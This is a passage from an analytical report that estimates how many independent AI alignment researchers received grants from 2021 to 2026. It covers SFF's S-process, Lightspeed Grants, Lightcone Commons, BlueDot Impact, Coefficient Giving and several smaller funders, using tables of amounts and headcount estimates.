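| Workshop | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 7, 5, 2, 1, 0 |
| Institute | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9, 8, 6, 4, 3 |

Priya goes first, and each turn moves $20,000:

| Turn | Priya funds | Tom funds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stipend (10) | Institute (9) |
| 2 | Stipend (8) | Institute (8) |
| 3 | Workshop (6) | Institute (6) |
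| 4 | Workshop (3) | Institute (4) |
| 5 | Nothing left | Institute (3) |

The stipend and the workshop get $40,000 each, and the institute gets $100,000. A payment from one evaluator also changes the other's next choice. On the third turn, Tom would have given the workshop its first $20,000, which he scored at 7, but Priya had just paid for it. He scored the workshop's second $20,000 at only 5, so he gave to the institute instead.

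The researcher gets a full six-month stipend even though Tom saw little value in it. SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, which should help people with unusual research agendas.

In a real round, the evaluators discuss the simulated result, change their curves and run the simulation again. The funder can also adjust the final amounts. In 2025 the software added an artificial evaluator whose curves were the average of the twelve real evaluators' curves. This evaluator accounted for $3.58 million of the recommendations.

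### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deducts earlier speculation grants from the amounts a round recommends. In its 2025 list, 82 of the 88 rows include a speculation grant, with a median of $40,000. Seven recipients, including James Payor, had speculation grants that exceeded their eventual recommendations, by a total of $590,000.

Speculation grants are also the usual way into a round. An applicant needs one to be sure of consideration, though a reader familiar with the process noted in the comments on the Lightcone Commons announcement that evaluators can admit an application without one. According to Granted AI (2026), a grant search site, over 95 percent of applicants automatically receive a speculation grant. If that's right, the requirement keeps out few of the people eligible to apply.

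Speculation grants made up $540,000 of the eventual $698,000 for the three individuals in the 2025 list, or 77 percent, compared with 22 percent for the round as a whole. The round itself added $58,000 for John Wentworth, $100,000 for David Lorell and nothing for Payor. Someone living on a grant may care more about the early speculation grant than about the final recommendation, which can take months.

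### Why SFF mostly funds organisations

The main reason is eligibility. According to Granted AI, applicants to the 2026 round had to be incorporated companies or nonprofits. An individual can still take part through a fiscal sponsor, as Wentworth, Lorell and Payor did. Applicants can change sponsors after the recommendations come out.

Some charities sponsor many projects. Ashgro appears as a receiving charity in eight of the 88 rows in 2025, and Lightcone Infrastructure receives money for four projects besides its own. A researcher could also set up a company, since the list includes several for-profit recipients, but that is a lot of administration for six months of work on a research question.

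Evaluators' time may be another reason. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), a four-time SFF evaluator, reports that more than 200 applications remained after the first filter in the 2026 round. Evaluators are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times as long on a round and still felt short of time. A $40,000 stipend therefore has to compete for evaluators' limited attention with grants many times its size.

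The 2025 amounts fit this explanation. The median of the 88 recommendations was $240,500, and only five were below $50,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's median research stipend, $40,000, would have been among the smallest.

In the second half of 2023, SFF and Lightspeed Grants ran rounds at the same time, with similar applicants and Tallinn as the largest funder of both. Lightspeed recommended money for 20 individual alignment researchers, while SFF's own round named none. This is partly because Lightspeed's amounts were settled first, and SFF's evaluators took them into account to avoid paying for the same thing twice. But a gap this large is hard to explain without the difference in who could apply.

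### The 2025 list

The 88 rows add up to the announced $34.33 million, so the list seems to be complete. Most of the money was for work on AI. The largest exceptions were SecureDNA ($1.5 million) and SecureBio ($754,000), which work on biosecurity, and the forecasting platform Metaculus ($750,000).

Four entries carry the name of the researcher whose work they support, leaving aside one university laboratory:

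| Entry | Recommended | Speculation grant | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $20,000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Ashgro, half each |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $130,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $210,000 | Good Forever Foundation |

The strict count includes Wentworth, Lorell and Payor. It excludes the Eisenstat programme, which is harder to classify. The programme is named after one researcher, but it received more than twice as much as Wentworth, which could pay for several people. Including it would raise the strict count to four and its share of the round's money from 2 percent to just under 4 percent.

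A few other rows could be mostly one person's work. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory ($140,000) and Live Theory ($128,000) are small enough to be one person's grant, but the list describes them as projects and doesn't give staff numbers. Missing Measures ($338,000) and Medronho ($564,000) have no description beyond their names. Neither count includes any of these rows.

The list gives no durations. At the rate of Wentworth's last stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund, $258,000 would cover about fifteen and a half months if all of it was for Wentworth's own pay.

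The 2025 round had a main track, a fairness track and a freedom track, each with its own evaluators. Evaluators in the main and freedom tracks recommended money for all three individuals, but those in the fairness track recommended nothing for any of them.

The 2026 round could change these figures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that it would distribute $20–40 million and planned to announce its recommendations throughout the autumn. Its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gave September as the expected date for the main round. If individuals' share stayed at 2 percent, they would receive $400,000 to $800,000.

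### Money that reached individuals through another fund

SFF and Lightspeed have also supported individuals indirectly, through the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2023 SFF recommended $564,000 for the fund and Lightspeed recommended $197,659, a total of $761,659. In the fund's last itemised list, 39 percent of its spending went to people in the strict count. At that share, about $297,000 of the total would have reached individual alignment researchers, enough for seven median stipends.

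These people are already in the Long-Term Future Fund's figures, so adding them here would count them twice. The 2025 list doesn't include the Long-Term Future Fund.

### What Lightspeed Grants paid in 2023

Lightcone Infrastructure set up Lightspeed Grants to make decisions faster than existing funders. According to Granted AI, individuals could apply, and EA Funds acted as fiscal sponsor for successful applicants. This sponsorship removed the main obstacle that individuals face at SFF.

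Lightspeed planned to give away about $5 million. It received around 600 requests, totaling about $150 million at the amounts applicants normally wanted and $350 million at the most they could use. One evaluator thought $15–20 million of the requests met the standard of earlier rounds at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, and expected Lightspeed to distribute $5–10 million.

Lightspeed's total was $9.62 million, near the top of that range and about 6 percent of what applicants normally wanted. The money came in two tranches, of about $5.67 million and $3.95 million. The list published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund has 95 rows with Lightspeed money, which add up to the stated total.

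Actual payments were probably a little lower, because speculation grants replaced the second tranche for four recipients, all of them organisations rather than individuals. For example, Lightspeed recommended $438,000 in the first tranche and $55,000 in the second for Orthogonal, an alignment research group that also had a speculation grant of $275,000. Orthogonal was due to keep the first tranche and the speculation grant, a total of $713,000, but lose the second tranche. The four deductions come to about $451,000, which leaves $9.17 million for Lightspeed to pay.

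The labels in this list are even shorter than Manifund's titles. Under the rules used for Manifund, 20 rows qualify for the strict count:

| Label | First tranche | Second tranche | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payor Alignment Research | $210,000 | $56,000 | $266,000 |
| Wang AI Safety Research | $233,500 | $11,000 | $244,500 |
| Carey AI Safety Research | $0 | $191,000 | $191,000 |
| Shard Theory Model Internals | $96,500 | $20,000 | $116,500 |
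| Raffel Alignment Methods Review | $0 | $111,000 | $111,000 |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $85,400 | $15,000 | $100,400 |
| Nabeshima Interpretability Study | $69,900 | $19,000 | $88,900 |
| Thibodeau Alignment Research | $71,000 | $17,000 | $88,000 |
| Levoso Algorithm Interpretability | $0 | $86,000 | $86,000 |
| Shai Interpretability Research | $57,500 | $18,000 | $75,500 |
| Farnik Interpretability | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
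| Bloom's Trajectory Models Study | $0 | $52,000 | $52,000 |
| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $31,900 | $19,000 | $50,900 |
| Jose Interpretability Research | $47,300 | $3,000 | $50,300 |
| LLM Safety Research | $0 | $44,000 | $44,000 |
| Bhatt AI Safety Research | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Fox Agency Research | $31,500 | $1,000 | $32,500 |
| Khan AI Debate Oversight | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
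| Pope Alignment Research | $9,800 | $1,000 | $10,800 |
| Krachun AI Safety Research | $8,900 | $1,000 | $9,900 |

The broad count adds three people: Howe ($5,900 for research on the safety of reinforcement learning), Hu ($10,600 for "upskilling") and Hiremath ($1,000 for interpretability tools).

Five of the 20 are doubtful. The "LLM Safety Research" label doesn't include a person's name, and "Shard Theory" is a research approach with several contributors, so that money may have gone to a team. The Raffel review could have been a university project. The research described in the labels for Bloom and Fox may not be about alignment. Three rows outside the count could belong in it: "Hebbar Cognition Theory" ($269,200), "Dupuis Cyborg Cognition" ($87,000) and "Monson Energy Surface Extraction" ($62,800). The plausible range is therefore 15 to 23.

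Six of the 20 received money only in the second tranche. If Lightspeed had stopped after the first, which was already larger than its planned budget, the strict count would have been 14.

The median total was $67,750, compared with $40,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. At $6,667 a month, it would pay for about ten months of research. The list doesn't include the grants' intended lengths, so the higher median could reflect longer grants, higher pay or money for computing and assistants. The largest awards, such as Wang's $244,500, may have paid more than one person.

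If all $1,738,200 went to stipends at that monthly rate, it would fund almost 22 person-years. Lightspeed was a major source of support for individuals in 2023. In this round, it recommended 83 percent as much for them as the Long-Term Future Fund did in the twelve months from May 2023, when that fund was short of money.

Others besides Jacques Thibodeau probably received money from more than one funder that year. Nathaniel Monson, whom the Long-Term Future Fund paid to retrain, is probably the Monson in the Lightspeed list, and Joseph Bloom, whom two Manifund donors supported, probably received the "Trajectory Models" grant. Payor appears again in SFF's 2025 list, and the two awards total $476,000.

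Lightspeed Grants seems to have run only one round. SFF's 2025 announcement lists no Lightspeed grants, and Lightcone Infrastructure's next programme of this kind was Lightcone Commons.

### Lightcone Commons in 2026

Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-process that is open to any funder giving away at least $100,000 a year. At its launch in July 2026, Oliver Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. The tentative commitments added up to about $24 million:

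| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz, main donor to Coefficient Giving | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| ARM Fund | about $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | about $300,000 |

Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* announces that the platform has decided the first round's grants and links to a report on them. The commitments were only plans, but they allow a rough projection for a $20 million round. If 2 percent went to individual alignment researchers, as at SFF in 2025, they would get $400,000, enough for about two people at SFF's average of $230,000. If 18 percent did, as at Lightspeed, they would get $3.6 million, enough for about 40 people at Lightspeed's average of $87,000. Sorting the published grants by the rules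 used for Lightspeed would give an actual count.

Several features of Lightcone Commons make the Lightspeed figure the better guide. Individuals can apply directly, and the application has only four required sections. Applicants no longer need a speculation grant to enter. Evaluators can keep to subjects they know and don't have to review every application, so a specialist can spend longer on a few small research proposals. Evaluators can also recommend people who haven't applied. Lightcone Commons also imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, all of which attract individuals.

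In the invented round above, Tom saved money because Priya paid for the workshop first. On Lightcone Commons, funders who want the same project instead split its cost in proportion to their budgets, so none of them has a reason to hold back and hope that someone else will pay. If two funders have equal budgets, and one would fund a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, the first pays $50,000 and the second pays $100,000, because they split the first $100,000 equally and the second funder covers the rest.

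The way evaluators are paid, however, could encourage them to recommend large grants to institutes over stipends for individuals. They earn 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them, which is $800 for a $40,000 stipend and $20,000 for a $1 million grant to an institute. To earn $20,000 from stipends of that size, an evaluator would have to assess and recommend 25 people. The platform takes another 3 percent. Funders pay both fees on top of the grants, so neither comes out of a researcher's stipend.

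Speed matters more to individuals than to most organisations. Applications for the first round closed on August 23. Recommendations were due by about October 23, with payment within a month after that. One reader worried that people could wait up to five months for a decision. Habryka replied that the average wait should be about two months once applications are always open, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027.

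Direct grants, which resemble speculation grants, are for urgent cases. A funder gives someone a budget to spend without waiting for the round. If that person pays a researcher $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the researcher goes back into the budget. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but wants most successful applicants in later rounds to receive at least part of their money within two weeks.

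Paying some researchers for services may be easier than giving them grants. An independent researcher in India suggested that a research contract would avoid the country's restrictions on foreign charitable donations. Habryka agreed that this might be much easier and said he would consider relaxing the platform's limits.

Small specialist funds can use the platform too. Max Harms manages a fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Harms planned to make very small grants through Lightcone Commons (*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms, 2026). Harms had also awarded $75,000 in prizes to about two dozen researchers, including $14,000 to Rubi Hudson. The prizes were separate from the platform and rewarded finished work by people who may have had salaries at the time, so neither count includes them.

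Even a careful count of the first round could miss people, because Lightcone Commons lets each funder decide whether to publish its grants. Evaluators can publish their own recommendations, including the amount each project received, which could fill some of the gaps. But if several funders split one stipend, combining their lists could count the same researcher more than once.

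## How much do larger and newer funders give to individuals?

BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, became a major funder of individuals in 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 84 career transition grants totalling $5.3 million, about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund spent on all its grants in its last reported period. Coefficient Giving's public entries for individuals' studies and career changes total $14.1 million for 2021 to 2024. Neither funder says how many of these people do alignment research, so outsiders can only estimate a range. Large government and company programmes add few people to either count because they mostly fund institutions.

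### Coefficient Giving's career funding

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and time to explore a new career. Applicants can live in any country and be at any career stage, but their plans must help reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future. The funder sets no limit on the number of grants and aims to review proposals within six weeks. It may turn down good applicants who already have equivalent funding, and it can change a grant if the person finds other income. As a result, fewer people should hold full stipends from both Coefficient Giving and a smaller fund at once.

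Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a typical grant size. Its examples of suitable applicants range from a software engineer who wants to study for three months to a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. Mathieu Putz, who worked on the team that runs the programme, wrote that most grants lasted less than a year, with PhDs as the main exception. The grants are one-off by default, and the team sometimes told people doing independent research that it was unlikely to renew their grants. Putz guessed that most recipients found paid positions in under a year, but gave no data. The Long-Term Future Fund was more willing to support the same person again.

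Of the four past recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles, three belong only in the broad count and one belongs in neither count. Alexandra Souly received support for a master's degree and a summer of study, and Robi Rahman for four months of part-time study and internships. Bryce Cai received a grant to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety. Cai planned to begin with introductory projects in areas such as interpretability, but took an internship at SecureBio and now works there. Cecil Abungu is in neither count because the grants were for AI governance research and then a PhD on law and AI.

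### What the public database shows

The database groups these recipients into a few large entries. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* is a single entry for 2022 to 2024 and doesn't give the number of recipients. An earlier programme has one entry for each of two years. These appear in Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* and in a Longterm Wiki copy with the same title, which lists the recipient as "Scholarship (Various)". Open Philanthropy also recorded a total for career transitions among people who had lost support after the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic fund.

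| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Early-career funding, 2021 (over two years) | $1,766,373 |
| Early-career funding, 2022 (over two years) | $4,830,145 |
| Career development and transitions, 2022–2024 | $6,759,767 |
| Transitions for FTX Future Fund grantees | $753,162 |
| Total | $14,109,447 |

The two early-career amounts are approximate, partly because tuition fees and exchange rates could change. The total is two and a half times the $5.65 million that the Long-Term Future Fund gave to people in the strict count across its last two lists. But the total covers a longer period, and much of it paid for degrees or work on other risks.

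Dividing the 2022–2024 entry by an assumed average grant gives a rough number of recipients:

| Assumed average | Basis | People | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,798 | Long-Term Future Fund's median skill-building grant | 325 | 108 |
| $40,000 | Long-Term Future Fund's median research stipend | 169 | 56 |
| $63,100 | BlueDot's average career transition grant | 107 | 36 |
| $100,000 | Several years of support for a degree | 68 | 23 |

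BlueDot's average is probably the best guide because its programme has a similar purpose, although it rarely pays for degrees. However, these recipients are in every field. Four of the nine example applicants in Coefficient Giving's description are considering technical AI safety or work close to it. At that share, 36 recipients a year would include about 16 in the broad count. The true share could be quite different, because the examples describe applicants the funder hopes to attract, not people it has funded.

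The strict count is even harder to estimate. Putz's comment about renewals confirms that the programme has funded some independent research, but most of the activities in its description are study, internships or exploration. If the whole entry had gone to six-month alignment stipends at $40,000, it would have supported 56 researchers a year. The real number is surely much lower, perhaps only a few.

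Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also supported individuals through its *Century Fellowship* for people early in their careers. Fellows who kept an existing position could receive up to $100,000. Neither count would include anyone already employed to do research.

### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot has four grant programmes, and its totals as of November 2026 give an average for each:

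| Programme | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid grants | 1,359 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
| Career transition grants | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,100 |
| Seed grants for new projects and organisations | 19 | $1.5 million | $78,900 |
| Media grants | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |

The career transition grants are the closest to stipends. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, they generally range from $20,000 to $200,000 and require full-time work. At the Long-Term Future Fund's median rate of $6,667 a month, the average grant would last about nine and a half months, compared with the six months that fund usually paid for. BlueDot may instead be paying higher rates for shorter periods.

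BlueDot also supervises its grantees more closely. They send weekly updates on what they have produced and learned, and they meet regularly with a staff member to decide whether to change the plan. If they find a full-time job, they return the unspent money. The agreement describes the money as a fellowship grant, not a salary or a payment for services. BlueDot usually decides on applications in about two weeks, roughly half as long as the Long-Term Future Fund took.

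BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge* described the programme as still in development in March 2026, so BlueDot probably made all 84 grants in about eight months. Some went to people working on biosecurity or policy. If BlueDot's grants had the same mix as the Long-Term Future Fund's last list (43 percent of rows in the strict count and 61 percent in the broad count), the strict count would include 36 people and the broad count 51. The strict count would then be equivalent to 54 a year, almost the same as the Long-Term Future Fund's 52 in 2023.

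This estimate could be too low or too high. BlueDot's programme is for personal transitions, while the Long-Term Future Fund's list includes grants to organisations, so the share of individual researchers could be higher at BlueDot. But many of BlueDot's grantees may be retraining and belong only in the broad count. A list with a one-line purpose for each grant would resolve most of this uncertainty.

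An early version of the rules for rapid grants, in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, typically excluded pay for the recipient's own time. The first 77 grants totaled just over $50,000, according to BlueDot Impact's *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*, and most paid a few hundred dollars for computing. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and began to fund events and other work. Opportunities for Youth's *BlueDot Impact Rapid Grants 2026* (2026) put the total at more than 88 grants and $91,000 by April 22. More than nine in ten of the current 1,359 grants must therefore have been made since then.

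The limit is now $20,000, and BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* lists time and living costs among the expenses a grant can cover. A few of the larger grants may therefore pay for a month or more of alignment research. Most probably don't, since the average grant is less than half the cost of a month at the Long-Term Future Fund's median rate.

Small grants on this scale could still overwhelm the broad count. If only one in ten paid for an alignment researcher's expenses, and each went to a different person, they would add 136 people. That is more than the Long-Term Future Fund's broad count for 2023 (95), but the money involved would be only about $430,000, so it makes sense to report rapid grants separately from stipends. BlueDot publishes a list of rapid grantees, except those who keep their grants private, so someone could sort the listed grants by hand.

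BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including Chad, China, India and Russia. This restriction might have ruled out a grant like the one the Long-Term Future Fund gave Sienka Dounia to move from Chad to London.

Some of BlueDot's money comes from Coefficient Giving, so adding the two funders' totals would count some dollars twice. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, lists $25.6 million over three years for BlueDot's general support. That is more than twice the total of all the grants BlueDot has made, about $11.9 million, although the award also has to pay for courses and staff. In May 2026, the two funders also began several weeks of jointly evaluating applications to Coefficient Giving's career programme, with Coefficient Giving making the final decisions.

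### Three smaller sources

The Transformative AI Fund's starting $1 million would pay for 25 research stipends of $40,000 each. If individual alignment researchers received the same share of the money as in the Long-Term Future Fund's last list of grants, it would pay for about ten.

Even ten may be an overestimate. EA Funds thinks the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and retraining grants, but lacks organisations able to hire people and run projects. It wants to help founders get started, and argues that whether a pilot project happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000. Neither count includes a founder's first salary. The fund's first quarterly report, due by the end of 2026, should show how much went to people who aren't founding anything. The totals could grow quickly, because EA Funds believes it could use several times its starting money.

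The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) launched in December 2023. A version of its *Grants* lists earlier awards that the fund's managers recommended through the Long-Term Future Fund, such as $200,000 for computing at David Krueger's research group in Cambridge, but gives no total or typical size for ARM Fund's own grants. Counting the listed awards as ARM Fund's would duplicate grants already in the Long-Term Future Fund's records.

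The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, has a larger budget. Its *Secure AI Grant* offered $4.5–5.5 million a year in 2025, mostly in grants of $10,000 to over $300,000, and was open to individuals, teams and organisations. A $5 million budget would cover two median stipends if individual alignment researchers received 2 percent of it, as at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or 22 if they received 18 percent, as at Lightspeed.

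Foresight Institute's next round, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, suits independent alignment researchers less well. It offers $30,000 to $100,000, along with office space and computing, and closed to applications on October 31, 2026. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. Many of the topics, such as nanotechnology and brain emulation, aren't alignment research. Applicants can let Foresight pass their proposals to Lightcone Commons, so the same project could later appear in both funders' records.

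### Why the Alignment Project adds so few people

UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a programme far larger than any of these. The institute chose 60 of 101 shortlisted applications. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average was £450,000 per project. That isn't certain, because the announcement describes the money as available, while UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes it as awarded.

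The Alignment Project's rules favour people with employers. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) requires a lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. PhD students can't lead a project unless the university employs them. The host receives the money, normally each month after the work is done, so someone without savings or a salary would struggle to begin. The programme also won't pay for training.

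The same document does allow independent researchers to apply, even alone, and says the institute will usually pair them with an organisation that receives and manages the grant. A researcher whose host only handles the money would belong in the strict count, like someone with a fiscal sponsor, but one who signs an employment contract to meet the rules would not, because they have become an employee.

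The announcement doesn't say how many of the 60 awards went to people who applied without an institution. It describes three projects, led by the nonprofit LawZero, by economists at Yale and MIT, and by physicists at Stanford. Even if one award in ten went to an independent researcher, that would be six people. Counting them would require going through the separate list of awardees and finding out who employed each lead applicant at the time.

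The institute had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but by August it had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

Company money often goes to institutions too. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, but "independent" there means outside the leading AI companies, so it includes researchers at institutions. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the universities of Illinois and Toronto in the second group of grantees of the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up with more than $10 million. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000, but only as credits for the company's model-training service. An independent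 researcher who received these credits would be in the broad count at most, and would still need money for living expenses.

### Fellowships

Many people who might once have applied for a stipend now join a paid fellowship instead. Larkin gives the terms of several, shown here with the pay for the Anthropic Fellows Program:

| Programme | Pay | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 12 weeks | $1,250 a week | $5,417 |
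| LASR Labs in London, 13 weeks | £15,000 | £5,000 |
| Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, five months | $8,400 a month | $8,400 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week | $16,683 |
| MATS Residency, 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | $12,917–$23,750 |

MATS pays a smaller monthly stipend than the Long-Term Future Fund's median, but it also provides catered meals, $2,000 a week for computing, and either housing in Berkeley or a housing allowance in London. Over 12 weeks, the computing budget ($24,000) is larger than the stipend ($15,000).

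Larkin describes MATS as the largest technical AI safety programme but doesn't give its number of places. According to Larkin, the Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applications, which implies at least 32 places. Those applications may have been for one cohort or several, so the number of places per year can't be calculated from these figures. The MATS Residency takes up to 30 people a year.

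Neither count includes fellows, such as those on a 12-week MATS fellowship, because the programme receives the grant rather than the researcher. The programme also selects the participants, finds them mentors and often shapes their projects, while the counts are meant to show how many people live on grants without that kind of organisation around them.

Including fellows would also count many people twice, because many of the Long-Term Future Fund's later stipends were programme extensions for people who had just finished MATS. Anyone who did MATS and received an extension in the same year would appear as both a fellow and a grantee. The strict count still includes these people once a fund pays them to continue on their own.

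MATS now offers its own extensions of 6–12 months, so the strict count could fall even if just as many people continued their projects. The count includes researchers whose extensions are paid for by an outside fund, but not those who stay in the programme with MATS funding.

The MATS Residency is the hardest program to leave out. It is for researchers who want to pursue their own long-term agendas with a high degree of independence, as many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees did. Residents receive a salary with benefits and spend at least a third of their time at a MATS office, so they are employees and fall outside both counts. But 30 residents would be more than half of the fund's strict count for 2023. Even at the lowest salary, a year's pay for 30 residents would be $4.65 million, more than twice what the fund gave the strict group in its last list.

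## How many people were funded in all, and what share of AI safety spending did they receive?

Funders paid about 91 people to do their own alignment research in 2023, the most in any year with usable records, but only about 23 in 2025. The number rose to about 57 in 2026, not counting Lightcone Commons, whose first round could have added 4 to 93 people. Individual researchers received about 2.5 percent of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024 and about 0.3 percent in 2025. Part of that drop is real, and part comes from a much wider definition of AI safety spending.

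### People funded each year

The table combines the strict counts for each funder. Each cell has a best estimate, with low and high estimates in brackets. The 2026 column leaves out Lightcone Commons.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | 9 (8–12) | 52 (44–59) | 52 (44–59) | 52 (36–64) | 7 (4–12) | 6 (3–11) |
| Its unpublished grants | 0 (0–2) | 10 (5–15) | 7 (3–10) | included above | 0 | 0 |
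| Lightspeed Grants | | | 20 (15–23) | | | |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | | | 0 | 2 (0–4) | 3 (3–4) | 5 (1–10) |
| Manifund regrantors | | | 12 (3–24) | 6 (3–12) | 11 (6–14) | 10 (5–13) |
| Coefficient Giving | | 3 (0–10) | 3 (0–10) | 3 (0–10) | 3 (0–10) | 2 (0–7) |
| BlueDot Impact | | | | | 0 | 36 (18–51) |
| People counted twice | | | −3 (−6 to −3) | −2 (−4 to 0) | −1 (−1 to 0) | −2 (−3 to 0) |
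| **Total** | **9 (8–14)** | **65 (49–84)** | **91 (59–123)** | **61 (35–90)** | **23 (12–40)** | **57 (24–92)** |

Two of the Long-Term Future Fund's lists run past the end of a year, so the table counts people by date of award. The fund's 2021 reports include 11 people but cover fourteen months, which is equivalent to about 9 people in twelve months. The low figures up to 2023 remove the doubtful cases and the high figures add them, which changes the count by roughly 15 percent either way.

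**Hidden grants.** Dividing the earlier estimates for those two lists (14 and 5 extra people) between the years gives 10 people in 2022 and 7 in 2023. The low figures assume about half as many people, and the high figures about one and a half times as many. A comparison by Manifund gives some support to adjustments of this size. EA Funds' payout chart shows 823 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, but its public database lists only 700, so about 15 percent are missing from the database.

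**The Long-Term Future Fund after April 2024.** The fund's last itemised list, in Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, has $2.23 million of awards dated January to April 2024, including grants to 21 people in the strict count. Manifund estimates that the fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024. At the same ratio of people to dollars, $5.5 million would have supported 52 people. The low estimate assumes that the pace halved after April.

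The fund's grantmaking then fell to only 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.16 million, according to both the chart and the database. If the mix of grantees was the same as in the fund's last itemised period, about 7 of those grants went to individual alignment researchers. For 2026 the database lists 13 grants and the chart shows 18, which would imply 5 to 7 people. The earlier limit of 40 to 50 people a year after March 2024 was an average over 29 months, and most of the people it allowed for must have received their money in 2024.

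**The other funders.** Several of these cells are projections from a single period:

- **Manifund.** The latest regranting cycle had 8 strict-count projects in the last nine months of 2025 and 5 in the first half of 2026. The table scales both up to a full year. For 2023 and 2024 it assumes the same share of the money (15 percent) and the same average grant ($23,000).
- **Survival and Flourishing Fund.** Its 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. If individuals again got 2 percent, that would be $1.26 million, enough for about five people at the 2025 average. The fund withdrew its 2026 recommendation for John Wentworth in October but had already paid a speculation grant, so at least one person belongs in the count.
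- **Coefficient Giving.** Three people a year is a guess. In September 2026 the funder handed its career programme to BlueDot.
- **BlueDot.** The low figure halves the earlier estimate of 36, in case most recipients were retraining. Manifund dates the programme's launch to May 2026, so all of these people received their grants in about six months.

The 2023 records include enough names to identify some people who were funded more than once. Jacques Thibodeau appears twice and Joseph Bloom probably three times, since Bergal and colleagues describe a $50,000 grant to Bloom in addition to the money from Manifund donors and Lightspeed. Removing the three extra entries lowers the total by about 3 percent. The best estimates for later years deduct the same percentage, and the low estimates deduct 10 percent.

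More recipients may overlap than the grant labels show. For example, Lightspeed's "Shard Theory" award could have gone to some of the same people as the Long-Term Future Fund's grant to Alexander Turner's team.

The yearly totals add up to 306, but many people had grants in more than one year. In the Long-Term Future Fund's records, 136 yearly entries came from 118 people. At that ratio, 306 entries would be about 265 different people over the six years.

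The broad count is higher and even less certain. If Coefficient Giving supported 16 people a year and Manifund's regrantors about 24, the total was about 167 in 2023 and 52 in 2025.

The totals leave out some funders entirely. The 2022 total is probably too low because there is no count of the individuals among the FTX Future Fund's grantees. The fund gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August that year. The Foresight Institute could have supported anywhere from 2 to 22 people in 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 but lists only those that pass through Manifund. The fall from 2023 to 2025 would be smaller if Foresight and the Tactical Opportunities Fund supported many individuals.

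### Money for individuals

The next table gives the best estimates in millions of dollars, with the range in the last row. The Long-Term Future Fund's row includes its unpublished grants.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | 0.66 | 2.72 | 2.62 | 2.11 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Lightspeed Grants | | | 1.74 | | | |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | | | 0 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.26 |
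| Manifund regrantors | | | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Coefficient Giving | | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| BlueDot Impact | | | | | | 2.27 |
| **Total** | **0.7** | **2.8** | **4.8** | **2.8** | **1.6** | **4.2** |
| Range | 0.6–1.0 | 2.2–3.6 | 3.7–6.3 | 1.5–4.1 | 1.1–2.8 | 1.6–7.0 |

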